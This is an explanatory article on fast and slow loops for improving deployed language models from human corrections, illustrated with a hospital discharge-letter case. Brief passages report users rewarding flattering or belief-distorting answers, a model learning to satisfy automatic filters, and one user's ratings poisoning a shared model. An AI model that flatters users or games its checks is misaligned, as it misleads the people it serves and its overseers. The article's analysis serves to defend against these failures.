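# Fast and slow feedback loops for improving deployed AI models from human corrections

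## What the fast loop and the slow loop are

People who use a deployed AI system often correct its output by rewriting a sentence, striking out a false claim or objecting to an answer. A *correction* is a person's change or stated objection to one output of a system in use. An organisation can use corrections in two ways. In the *fast loop*, it stores a correction, or an instruction derived from one, and supplies that to the system when a similar request arrives. This changes later outputs within seconds to hours without changing the model. In the *slow loop*, the organisation collects many corrections, filters them, retrains the model on those that remain and releases the new version. Retraining changes the model's *parameters* (or weights), the numbers inside a model that training sets.

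Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters from patients' notes. One draft says "no known drug allergies", although a nurse's admission note records a rash after penicillin. The doctor who checks the draft changes the line to "allergic to penicillin (rash)" and signs the letter. This corrects the letter but doesn't change the model, which will still tend to leave out information that appears only in the nursing notes when it drafts the next patient's letter.

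The hospital can act on the correction that same day by storing an instruction such as "check the nursing notes before writing that a patient has no allergies", which the software adds to later requests for letters. Instead, or as well, it can save the signed letter with the notes that went into the draft, and next month retrain the model on it together with a few thousand others.

The doctor's edit contains a fact about one patient and a lesson that applies to all patients. If the hospital stores the fact and the software supplies it for another patient, the fast loop has produced a new allergy error. Every stored item therefore needs a *scope*, the set of requests it should apply to, and the hospital can't determine that scope from the edit alone.

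Hospitals produce many edits. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study of 100 admissions, physicians revised summaries of hospital stays toward a quality standard, editing on average 31.5% of a model-written summary and 44.8% of a physician-written one. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that at a Dutch academic hospital, both reviewers trusted 249 of 292 model-written summaries and 279 of the physicians' own. Nine of the model-written summaries were rejected.

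Such edits may not all be fit for training. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun et al., 2026) examined 30,000 encounters from a deployed product that drafts clinical notes from recorded visits. It estimates that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support. Suppose the penicillin rash appeared in no note, and the patient mentioned it at the bedside. The doctor's edit would look the same, but the model could not have produced the right line from its inputs. A model trained on enough of these edits may learn to write down allergies for which it has no evidence.

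### One output, two places to change it

Both loops act on a single expression, which Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, use for a system that adapts in both ways:

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \phi)$$

Here $x$ is the request (the patient's notes and the instruction to write a letter), $\theta$ the model's parameters, $\phi$ the patches and $y$ the letter. A *patch* is one active item in the fast loop: a stored correction, an instruction to the model, or a rule that checks or alters the output. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for a probability distribution over possible letters, and $\sim$ means that the system draws one letter from it, so repeating a request can yield a different letter.

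The *raw output* is what the system draws from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \varnothing)$, with no patch active. The doctor receives the *served output*, which reflects all active patches. The two can differ for a long time. For example, with the allergy instruction in place, the hospital may serve correct letters for months while the raw output still omits the rash.

The fast loop replaces $\phi$ with a new set $\phi'$ and leaves $\theta$ unchanged. The slow loop replaces $\theta$ with $\theta'$. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that carry experience from one task to the next, gives a general form of this split, in which an update takes the current parameters, the state outside the parameters and some new experience, and returns new parameters and new outside state. If the model is frozen, only the outside state changes. Retraining by itself does not change $\phi$,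 so on the day the hospital releases its new model, letters come from $\pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x, \phi)$, which combines the new parameters with patches that somebody wrote to compensate for the old ones.

People usually change $\phi$ through the prompt or through retrieval. A *prompt* is the text that a model receives before it answers, including standing instructions that the user may never see. In *retrieval*, software searches a store for items that resemble the incoming request and copies the best matches into the prompt. The store that holds the patches is called the *correction memory*. People usually change $\theta$ by *fine-tuning*, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. For the hospital, these examples would be patients' notes paired with signed letters, and each training step would shift the parameters slightly to make letters like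 the signed ones more probable.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of learning at two speeds predates language models. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave every connection in a small neural network two weights, a slow one for long-term knowledge and a fast one that changes quickly and decays toward zero. The effective weight was the sum of the two, so the fast weights formed a "temporary overlay" on the slow ones. They taught the network 100 random associations and then five new ones, which damaged its memory of the originals. When they rehearsed only ten of the original hundred, the other ninety at first improved almost as much as the ten. In their scheme, the newer knowledge returns once the fast weights have decayed. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*,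 proposed a similar division for the brain, in which the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and acts as the neocortex's "teacher" by later reinstating the experience there, changing the neocortex a little each time. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016) returned to fast weights, using them as a memory of a network's recent states. Tiwari and colleagues applied the terms to language models, with text as the fast weights and parameters as the slow ones. The terms can mislead because their meanings vary. Hinton and Plaut's fast weights were themselves parameters, while in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) the term refers to a numerical memory inside the model that changes while it processes a single sequence. The fast loop for human corrections changes no weights, and its patches do not decay by themselves. An instruction about allergies,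 for example, stays unless somebody deletes it or sets it to expire.

McClelland and colleagues also explained why a network should not write each new fact straight into its slow weights. Training on new material can overwrite old abilities because the same parameters store both, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting* (the paper uses the older name, catastrophic interference). They trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim and cannot fly. When they presented the penguin repeatedly on its own, the network learned it quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Mixing the penguin in with the original facts made learning much slower but did very little damage. A hospital that retrained its model on each corrected allergy line as it arrived, and on nothing else,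 would risk the same kind of damage as presenting the penguin on its own.

Language models still show the effect. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison on one small model that measured success with an exam rather than users' corrections. LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that modifies every layer of the model, corrected 83.3% of the errors but lowered other capabilities by 17 to 75 percentage points. A method that kept the original parameters frozen corrected only 53.3% of the errors but preserved every capability tested.

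### How the loops compare

| | Fast loop | Slow loop |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Patches, $\phi$ | Parameters, $\theta$ |
| Delay | Seconds to hours | As long as collection, filtering, training and approval take |
| Reach | Requests within a patch's scope, if retrieval finds the patch | Potentially every request, including kinds nobody had in mind |
| Cost | Little to write a patch; often more text to process per request | High for each retraining; no extra text afterwards |
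| Reversal | Delete one patch | Restore the whole previous version |
| Inspection | People can read the patch | People must infer the change, mostly from tests |

Training can be a small part of the slow loop's delay. The frozen-base method in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, which trains a small added component, took about 25 minutes from start to finish on an Apple M4 chip. A large model needs far more computing, but a hospital would probably still spend most of the month waiting for enough letters, throwing out edits that the notes do not support, and testing the result.

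The main argument for a slow loop is that retraining can correct a wider range of errors than an added instruction can. The allergy instruction doesn't help with a letter that omits a blood thinner, even if the model made both omissions because it overlooked the nursing notes. Retraining might fix both, but it might also change how the model writes about something unrelated, because all requests share the same parameters. Tiwari and colleagues argue that changes to the context alone typically cannot match what parameter updates achieve. Their evidence comes from automatic rewards on tasks such as mathematics and code, so it applies only indirectly to human corrections.

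The two kinds of reversal differ in how much they undo. Deleting a patch removes only that patch. Restoring last month's parameters, one form of *rollback*, removes the allergy lesson along with everything else the model learned in the same run, because training doesn't store one doctor's correction in a separate part of the model. Neither kind of reversal recalls a letter that has already left the hospital.

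*LLM-as-RNN* (Lu, Tamo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a frozen model's memory in ordinary language and rewrites it after feedback, and lists the readable trace among the method's advantages. A hospital pharmacist could read the allergy instruction and object to it, which nobody can do with a few billion model weights. Still, reading an instruction does not show whether the model will follow it. With several hundred patches in force, it would be hard to predict from the text alone how they combine.

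### The Digital Apprentice's two phases

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) arranges the loops in sequence. The design is for AI agents that learn one professional's way of working and gain autonomy skill by skill. In Phase 1, each human correction becomes a preference pair, which consists of the version the professional preferred and the version they rejected for the same request. At the hospital, these would be the signed letter and the draft. The system stores the pairs in a separate memory for each organisation, so one hospital's corrections do not affect another's letters. The memory also includes comparisons from an automatic scorer, at a lower weight. When a new request arrives, the software retrieves stored pairs to guide the output. Outputs adapt within hours while the model stays unchanged, and Weber and Taneja describe the phase as fully reversible.

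Phase 2 begins when the accumulated pairs pass thresholds for number and statistical significance. The system then exports them for retraining, which can use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the preferred text, or direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred version relative to the rejected one. A scorer rates the retrained model's outputs on several dimensions, and the system blocks the update if quality has fallen.

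This order is sensible because people can read and delete a mistaken correction where it first takes effect, and the wait gives contradictory corrections time to turn up before any of them reach the parameters. But the hand-over depends on thresholds, and Weber and Taneja leave the choice of thresholds for each field to future work. They give no numbers and name no statistical test. The allergy case suggests that the choice will be hard. A fault that can kill a patient but appears in only one letter in two thousand could take years to reach a count that a disagreement over abbreviations reaches in a week.

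Their pilot does not help with this. It used 40 to 60 prompts per arm. A Qwen model wrote the outputs, and a Gemma model scored them on six qualities, including fidelity to the expert's method, actionability and safety. The mean score was 0.717 with plain retrieval from a body of professional material, and 0.957 when the system also had structured accounts of the professional's method and style. The mean fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic. Switching to a policy that merges differing candidate answers brought it back to 0.957.

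The judging model assigned all of these scores before a human had validated or corrected the outputs, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests. They present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanisms and claim no general result. They retrained no model, so Phase 2 remains a proposal. The pilot also provides little evidence for Phase 1, because it compares ways of setting up the system and of switching its policy but does not measure whether earlier corrections improve later outputs.

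## Recording corrections and deciding which loop may use them

The signed discharge letter includes the line "allergic to penicillin (rash)" but not the doctor's reason for writing it. It also doesn't show whether the notes mentioned the rash, or whether the model or one of the hospital's own patches produced the wrong line. The hospital has to save those facts when the doctor makes the edit, because a month later the patches, and perhaps the model, will have changed, and it may be impossible to reconstruct what happened.

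### What a correction record contains

| Field | In the penicillin case | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The instruction and all the notes the model received | Checking whether the notes support the edit; rerunning the case on a new model |
| Raw output | The letter the model writes with no patch active | Separating the model's errors from errors that patches cause or hide |
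| Served output | The letter the doctor saw | Establishing what the doctor objected to |
| Corrected text | The signed letter | Training on the preferred version; testing new models against it |
| Reason | "Rash after penicillin, see nurse's admission note" | Setting the scope; telling an error from a preference |
| Author | The doctor's role and a coded identifier | Checking authority; limiting one person's influence; allowing for strict and lenient reviewers |
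| Model version | The release that wrote the draft | Setting aside corrections of errors that a newer release no longer makes |
| Active patches | Each patch in force, with its version | Finding the patch behind an error; retiring patches after retraining |

The raw output takes the most computation to collect. When patches are active, the software has to write each letter a second time without them, and one extra draft may not reveal an error because the model's output varies. If the unpatched model omits the rash in half of its drafts, a single draft has an even chance of including it, while five drafts would all include it only about 3% of the time. A hospital could reduce the computation by generating raw outputs only for corrected letters and a random sample of the rest. Without any raw outputs, it can't detect *masking*, in which the fast loop keeps a model's error out of the slow loop's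 training data.

A menu with five entries (wrong fact, omission, unsupported claim, new information, style) would let the doctor record the reason for an edit in a few seconds. "New information" would mark edits that the model's inputs don't support, such as a rash mentioned only at the bedside. Jeong and colleagues' findings suggest that doctors would choose it often.

Weber and Taneja describe a smaller record, which adds only a weight and an origin label to each preference pair. This record is enough for preference training, but anyone reading it would have to guess from the two texts whether the doctor objected to the missing allergy or to the tone.

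The hospital should also log the letters that doctors sign unchanged. It needs them to calculate a correction rate, and a letter signed unchanged is some evidence that the draft was acceptable, provided the doctor read it.

### Edits, objections, ratings and implicit signals

Edits supply the exact replacement text, but they mix corrections of errors with matters of taste. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, clinicians revised names, dosages and test details. They also turned paragraphs into bullet lists, moved surgical history under its own heading and deleted repeated text. A model trained on whole edited letters will learn these style preferences along with the factual corrections.

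A discarded draft carries even less information, because the draft may have been wrong or the clinician may just have known what to write. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians who answered 919 messages over 16 weeks. The clinicians began from a blank reply in 42% of cases, and only 43% of the replies that began from a draft used more than a tenth of the draft's text.

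A written objection explains what is wrong but may not supply the right text. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the detail of an objection matters. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult prompts, mainly on software and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert errors, such as by swapping cause and effect or deleting an essential condition. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote objections at three levels of detail. It and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to repair the answers.

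| What the repairing model received | Small model (Qwen3-8B) | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| No objection | 49.2% repaired | 86.3% repaired |
| "This is wrong" | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| A description of the problem | 65.9% | 92.8% |
| An explanation of how to fix it | 80.8% | 95.6% |

The objections were accurate by design, so the figures show how much a correct objection helps, as judged by a model. Even just "wrong" helped, but the small model gained three times as much from an explanation of the fix. This is a good argument for asking the doctor for a reason.

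Ratings take less effort, but few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. People who do rate tend to have had an unusually good or bad experience. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) studied an assistant for recipes and do-it-yourself jobs, and found that ratings averaged 3.44 out of 5 but clustered around 1 and 5.

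Implicit signals are behaviour that suggests dissatisfaction, such as repeating a request or replying with irritation. They are more common. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each follow-up message and found a signal in about 8% of turns, nearly all negative. The model's labels matched those of human raters in 75% of a hand-checked sample, and in 85% of the negative cases. The model often misclassified pasted error messages as complaints until the researchers added a step to remove them. A hospital would face a similar problem with a message such as "terrible night, severe pain", which describes the patient, not the draft.

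### How reliable feedback in real conversations is

Researchers disagree on how much feedback ordinary conversations contain. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models, and classed about 82% of users' follow-up messages as neutral and 17% as negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand for *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. They counted a rephrased request, or a request for missing information, as negative feedback, which explains part of the gap, and their small sample may explain more. Two hospitals using these definitions could report very different complaint rates for the same system.

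People can apply a definition of feedback fairly consistently. Two of Liu and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini did much worse on the 109 conversations they labelled in full. Only 61.1% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 35.9% of the actual feedback. A slow loop that used this detector would train the model on many messages that correct nothing and miss most of those that do. Newer models may do better, but an organisation would need its own hand-labelled sample to check.

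Even a clear signal of satisfaction may reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found users praising a model for complying with harmful requests, and *WildReward* found users complaining after a model had correctly refused one. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They used a model to flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found that users approved of these more often than average. Approval was also above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but below average where they had acted on the assistant's words or judgements, often with signs of regret. This suggests that people rarely mark down an error they haven't noticed. However, users chose whether to rate and rated whole conversations, so the result doesn't show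 what they would have thought of a better answer. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update that ratings of this kind may have helped make more flattering.

Outside annotators may judge a conversation differently from the user who had it. In the study of recipes and do-it-yourself jobs, annotators agreed with one another on 80% of conversations (kappa 0.59) but with the users' ratings on only 61% (kappa 0.22). The researchers attribute the lower agreement with users to the annotators' stricter criteria. Users may also know things the annotators don't, such as whether a shelf they put up has held.

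A valid objection may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to classify whether each piece of feedback from real conversations should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it classified 47.9% that way. A human annotator judged 86.1% of a sample of these classifications correct. On this estimate, if an organisation trained a shared model on all such feedback, about half of it would reflect only one person's wishes.

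The same researchers disagree with Liu and colleagues about whether the remaining feedback helps. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and fine-tuned two small models on the rewrites. One of them, Vicuna-7B, scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short human-written questions, when trained on WildChat rewrites that used the complaint, and 6.38 when trained on rewrites from scratch. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, it scored 23.4 with rewrites that used the complaint and 28.0 with rewrites from scratch.

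Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automatic judges make the benefit of feedback hard to see. In 1,000 real cases, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. But when only the revision made with feedback resolved the issue, an automatic judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the small one.

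Neither result is conclusive. On real conversations, the automatic measure of whether a revision had resolved the issue agreed poorly with human annotators (kappa 0.24). It also scored whether the revision did what the user wanted, which favours a model that has read the request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues retrained nothing, so their evidence bears most directly on the fast loop. Biased judging may account for some of Liu and colleagues' poor WildBench scores, but GPT-4 graded both WildBench and MT-Bench, and it isn't obvious why a general bias against feedback would leave MT-Bench scores unaffected.

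### Weighting human corrections and automatic comparisons

Weber and Taneja weight signals according to their quality. A human correction has a weight of 1.0, and an automatic comparison has a weight between 0.2 and 0.5 (0.35 in their pilot). To produce automatic comparisons, the system writes several candidate outputs for one request, a scorer ranks them, and each rejected candidate is paired with the best one. They report no experiment that compares different weights.

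These weights protect human judgement less than they seem to. If the system writes eight candidates for a discharge letter, the scorer produces seven pairs with a combined weight of 2.45, while the doctor's correction of the same letter adds 1.0. Unless training also limits the total weight of automatic pairs, the scorer will have more than twice the doctor's influence. A human acceptance also counts 1.0, so a doctor who signs the letter without reading it contributes as much as one who notices a missing allergy.

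There is good reason to give the scorer's comparisons a low weight. *UXBench* (2026) compared the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 with feedback from real users. The models recognised 42.6% to 59.4% of the unsatisfactory answers when scoring on a simple scale, and 20.0% to 42.4% when using detailed rubrics. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' result is more troubling for a slow loop, because their judge did badly when the human had supplied something the model couldn't find by itself. A low weight reduces the effect of each wrong comparison, but if the scorer keeps making the same mistake, collecting more comparisons adds to the error.

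### What the fast loop can accept

The fast loop can act on a single correction if it comes from a trusted person, has a narrow scope and is easy to withdraw. Waiting for a second opinion would make the loop much slower, and an incorrect patch with a narrow scope affects few letters before somebody removes it. "Trusted" should mean authorised to make that particular correction. For example, a ward doctor can correct an allergy line on that ward, but the pharmacy should make any change to the hospital's standard dosing advice.

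*MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for AI agents from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, sets the scope of each correction it detects in conversation by classifying it as task-temporary, scenario-specific or long-term. It stores no new memory for a task-temporary correction, and it stores a scenario-specific one with the conditions under which it applies. At the hospital, "make this shorter, her daughter will be reading it" is temporary. "Check the nursing notes before writing that a patient has no allergies" is scenario-specific and applies to discharge letters. The penicillin allergy itself is a lasting fact about one patient and belongs in that patient's chart, where it will be included in every later request about that patient and in no others.

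The hospital can then accept a patch if its record names an author with the right authority, states the scope in terms that software can check (such as the ward and the document type) and gives an expiry date. Withdrawing a patch also has to remove its copies, because if a colleague has pasted the allergy instruction into another ward's prompt, deleting the original leaves that copy in force.

If the surgical ward's patch applies only to surgical letters, the medical ward will keep receiving the same error until somebody there notices it. Widening the patch's scope should still require more evidence than creating it did, such as a second correction from another ward. For severe errors, a hospital could make an exception and have a pharmacist review the wider patch the same day.

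### What the slow loop should require

Retraining can affect every letter, and nobody can remove one correction from the parameters afterwards, so a correction should pass more checks before it enters the training set. The hospital should first merge duplicates. If one faulty template causes the same wrong line in 300 letters, doctors will correct it 300 times, and training on all 300 corrections may give that line too much weight. The merged record should keep a count to show how common the error was. Software that looks for near-duplicates also needs to handle small differences carefully, because two corrections may be identical except for "10 mg" in one and "100 mg" in the other.

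The next consideration is whether people agree. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) found that one rater's score of a dialogue had almost no reliability on most of the qualities it studied. Adjusting for how strict each rater was produced a usable signal, because raters agreed on which dialogues were better even where their scores differed. The hospital could show a second doctor the notes and both versions of a line, without revealing which is the correction, and ask which is better. It can also use the author field to adjust for doctors who change nearly everything.

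This check is the most likely to remove rare but correct objections. Suppose only one doctor in ten would recognise a particular drug interaction. If a specialist submits a correction about it and the hospital asks one randomly chosen colleague to confirm, the hospital will reject the correction nine times out of ten. The hospital would lose fewer sound corrections if it asked the second reviewer to look for evidence instead of voting, because a doctor who wouldn't have noticed the interaction can still find it in the formulary. When reviewers disagree about something serious, the hospital should send the case to a specialist and keep the record whatever the outcome.

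Some corrections will contradict one another. For example, one doctor may move allergies to the top of the letter and another may move them back beside the medication list. Keeping only the latest correction would make the training data depend on who edited last, while a majority vote would let a large department overrule a small one with different needs. *MindMemOS* handles contradictions in stored memories with one model call to identify the problem and another to plan a change. When it is unclear which record is newer or whether two records concern the same thing, it generally links them and keeps both. For training data, the equivalent is to add the condition that separates the cases, such as whether the letter is paediatric, or to leave both corrections out. Leaving them out removes examples on the questions where the model has least guidance.

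Limiting each person's influence keeps one prolific editor from setting the hospital's style, but it also discards expertise. If a pharmacist wrote 400 of 2,000 corrections and the hospital caps each person at 1% of that total, only 20 of the pharmacist's corrections remain, even though the pharmacist's corrections may be the most accurate in the set. The hospital could admit more of them after independent checks, but these would take another pharmacist's time.

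Privacy checks matter more in the slow loop than in the fast loop, where the hospital can delete a stored item. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) note in *Tuning without Peeking* that attackers can sometimes extract training data from a language model. The hospital can remove names and addresses with little loss, but removing ages and dates can erase the reason for a correction, because a dose that is right for an adult may be wrong for a four-year-old.

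Finally, the hospital should set some corrections aside for testing before it trains the model. It should split them by patient and incident, because if one letter about an admission is used for training and another for testing, the model could pass the test by memorization. Holding out some corrections removes little training evidence when there are thousands of corrected abbreviations, but with only three examples of a missed blood thinner, holding out one removes a third of the evidence, and a test with one case proves very little.

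The losses also accumulate. If five checks each keep 80% of the sound corrections, and their mistakes are independent, only about 33% of the sound corrections get through all five. The hospital should therefore record which check removed each correction and have someone reread a sample of the rejected ones, starting with those for severe errors. If a filter is automatic, a model may also learn to satisfy it without getting better at the task.

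### Low correction rates and planted errors

A hospital would naturally take a falling correction rate as a sign that the model is improving. Weber and Taneja use this rate to decide how much autonomy an AI agent should have. For a window $W$ of consecutive outputs, they define it as

$$\rho(W) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{x \in W} c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 if output $x$ needed a human correction and 0 otherwise. An agent can move up a level when $\rho$ is below a threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier, provided a human authorises the move and any validated quality scorer is satisfied.

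The hospital can count only the errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers correct nothing that was already right, the observed error rate is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors caught. When tired reviewers go from catching 80% of errors to 40%, the observed rate halves even though the model hasn't improved. The agent may then receive more autonomy because reviewers are missing more errors. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this danger and recommend "periodic seeded checks", but don't say how many or how often.

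In a seeded check, the hospital puts known errors into some drafts and counts how many the reviewers find. Suppose it plants 50 and reviewers catch 35, or 70%. If doctors correct 2% of ordinary letters, the true error rate is about 2% ÷ 0.70, or 2.9%. In a month with 5,000 letters, doctors would correct 100 and sign about 43 letters that still contain errors. With only 50 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 56% to 81%, which puts the true error rate between roughly 2.5% and 3.6%.

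The calculation holds only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as natural ones. The review *For the record* reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader must notice what is missing. Suppose half of the 50 planted errors were wrong facts and half were omissions, and reviewers caught 22 of the wrong facts and 13 of the omissions, for the same total of 35. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, however, an audit of 50 model-written drafts found six omissions and one fabrication. If the hospital's natural errors had that mix, reviewers would catch only 57% of them, and the true error rate would be 3.5%.

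In that audit, the draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, which served as an accidental planted error. Of the six physicians who used the draft to write notes, five removed the claim, and the least experienced left it in. One case can't establish a catch rate, but it suggests that the hospital should calculate catch rates by physician experience and type of error.

The software must stop any letter that contains a planted error from leaving the hospital, even if the doctor signs it. The correction record must mark the error as planted, or the slow loop will train on corrections of mistakes the model never made. Doctors should know that these checks take place but not when, since people who expect a test will probably read more carefully than usual.

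### Deliberate corruption and limits on influence

Careful reviewing doesn't protect the slow loop from someone who deliberately submits wrong corrections. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's ratings can change a model for everyone.

Capping the number of corrections from each person doesn't prevent one person from dominating a subject. Suppose the hospital trains on 3,000 corrections and allows each person 30, or 1%. If only 40 of the 3,000 concern penicillin, one person can supply three-quarters of them. The hospital would need a second cap for each subject, which would restrict rare subjects with a single expert the most. Any cap also depends on knowing who made each correction. Staff accounts make this feasible in a hospital, unless a ward shares one login, but a member of the public can open many accounts with a chatbot.

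Labiad and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for an unusual kind of training. Their method proposes a small change to the model, compares the changed model with the current best on the whole dataset, keeps the winner and repeats. Training never uses an individual example directly, only the outcome of each comparison. In the case they analyse, $s$ independent votes decide each comparison by majority, and an attacker who knows everything about the system can alter $m$ of them each time. After $b$ comparisons, the probability that the attacker has changed the final model satisfies

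$$P(\text{different final model}) \le b\,\frac{2m+1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

Altering $m$ votes can reverse a majority only if the honest vote was nearly tied, and near-ties become rarer as more people vote. Each extra comparison gives the attacker another chance, so the bound grows with $b$.

With a million votes in each of 100 comparisons, one altered vote has at most a 12% chance of changing the result. With ten altered votes the bound rises to 84%, and with 13 or more it exceeds 100% and is no longer useful. A hospital with 3,000 voters and ten comparisons would get a bound of 22% for one altered vote. The real risk may be much lower than these bounds. But the calculation assumes independent votes, which is doubtful for doctors who follow the same departmental guideline, and even a low bound doesn't rule out a mistake that most voters share.

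The guarantee doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning, where each correction changes the parameters directly, without a majority vote. Labiad and colleagues' method would also restrict what the hospital could teach. Each comparison between two models conveys only which one won, which is one bit of information, so 100 comparisons convey at most 100 bits from all the corrections together. Labiad and colleagues report gains on mathematics benchmarks within a few hundred model evaluations, but it is doubtful that so few bits could convey something as specific as the penicillin lesson. The voting rule also limits the influence of a lone nurse who is right about a rash as much as that of a saboteur. A hospital that relies on such limits would need another way to handle lone objections, such as having a pharmacist check each one against the notes.

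## Changing outputs without changing the model's parameters

Once the hospital has accepted the doctor's allergy correction, it can apply the correction to later letters in several ways. The software can copy the correction into the prompt when a similar request arrives, or the hospital can turn it into a general instruction. A second model can revise drafts that the correction applies to, or a rule can check each finished letter. The hospital can also combine these methods.

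| Mechanism | What the hospital stores | What triggers it | Effect on the letter | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved corrections | Past requests, each with its correction | A new request that resembles a stored one | The model reads the correction before it writes | Delete the entry |
| General instructions | Short directions based on corrections | Every request, or every request of a stated type | The model reads the instruction before it writes | Delete or reword the instruction |
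| Separate corrector | Corrections, plus a trained model that applies them | A similarity score or classifier that links the request to a stored correction | The corrector answers in place of the main model, or edits its draft | Delete the correction and keep the corrector |
| Output rules | A condition and an action | Text in the finished draft, or in the draft and the notes together | Software blocks, flags or edits the draft | Switch off the rule |

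### Retrieving similar corrections into the prompt

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) paired the language model GPT-3 with a growing table of misunderstood questions and users' clarifications. In one example, a user asks for a word similar to "good" and GPT-3 answers "wood", which sounds similar. The user explains that "similar to" means similar in meaning, and the software stores the explanation with the question. When someone later asks for a word similar to "surprised", the software finds the stored question, checks that the two questions are similar enough, and adds the explanation to the prompt. GPT-3 then answers "amazed".

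GPT-3 also wrote out its interpretation of each question, so a user who didn't know the answer could still correct a misunderstanding. A hospital's system could list the notes it used for the allergy line. Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that the stated interpretation can be wrong even when the answer is correct, so this check isn't foolproof.

In tests of the system, simulated users supplied an accurate clarification after some or all of GPT-3's misinterpretations. On five kinds of word question, GPT-3 interpreted 37% of requests correctly without a memory and 98% when it could retrieve clarifications from one. Filling every prompt with as many recent clarifications as would fit reached 80% and cost about three times as much as retrieval. On unscrambling words, though, retrieval scored 90% and filling the prompt scored 91%.

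Later systems store more about when a correction applies. In *CounterMem*, Pu, Tang and Zhang (2026) give the example of a database query that should find people aged at least 18 but finds only those above 18. Their system tries small changes to the failed query, runs each from the same starting point, and stores a change only if a checker scores it higher. The record includes the wrong and right versions, the test results and a condition for using the correction, in this case that the request includes the boundary age. On a later task, the system discards records whose conditions don't fit and passes up to three close matches to a small trained selector, which picks one or none. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the method raised success by an average of 12.6 percentage points across 12 benchmarks.

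The feedback in those benchmarks came from tests, proof checkers and solvers. No program can check a discharge letter as decisively, but the hospital can rerun the penicillin case several times with the patch in place before relying on the patch.

Deleting an entry stops the software from retrieving it again, but doesn't clear text it has already copied into an open conversation. A doctor in the middle of a session may keep seeing the effect of a deleted correction until the session ends.

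### Rewriting corrections as general instructions

A retrieved correction helps with letters like the one that prompted it, while a general instruction can cover letters that look quite different because somebody has worked out the lesson in advance. For example, a pharmacist could read 40 allergy corrections and write one instruction based on them, or a language model could draft it.

In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) automate this by giving one model three jobs. The Generator attempts a task, the Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the Curator turns the lessons into short entries for a "playbook" that goes into later prompts. Each entry has an identifier and counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful. Ordinary software merges new entries into the playbook, and a separate step removes near-duplicates.

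Zhang and colleagues keep the entries separate to avoid a failure they call *context collapse*. They observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model rewrites all of its notes after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark of work in simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes.

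This single case study can't establish how often collapse happens, but it shows that one routine rewrite can delete more than 99% of the notes. Lu and colleagues' method, which rewrites its memory within a fixed length, improved accuracy by an average of 6.5% over baselines that include MemPrompt, but it carries the same risk.

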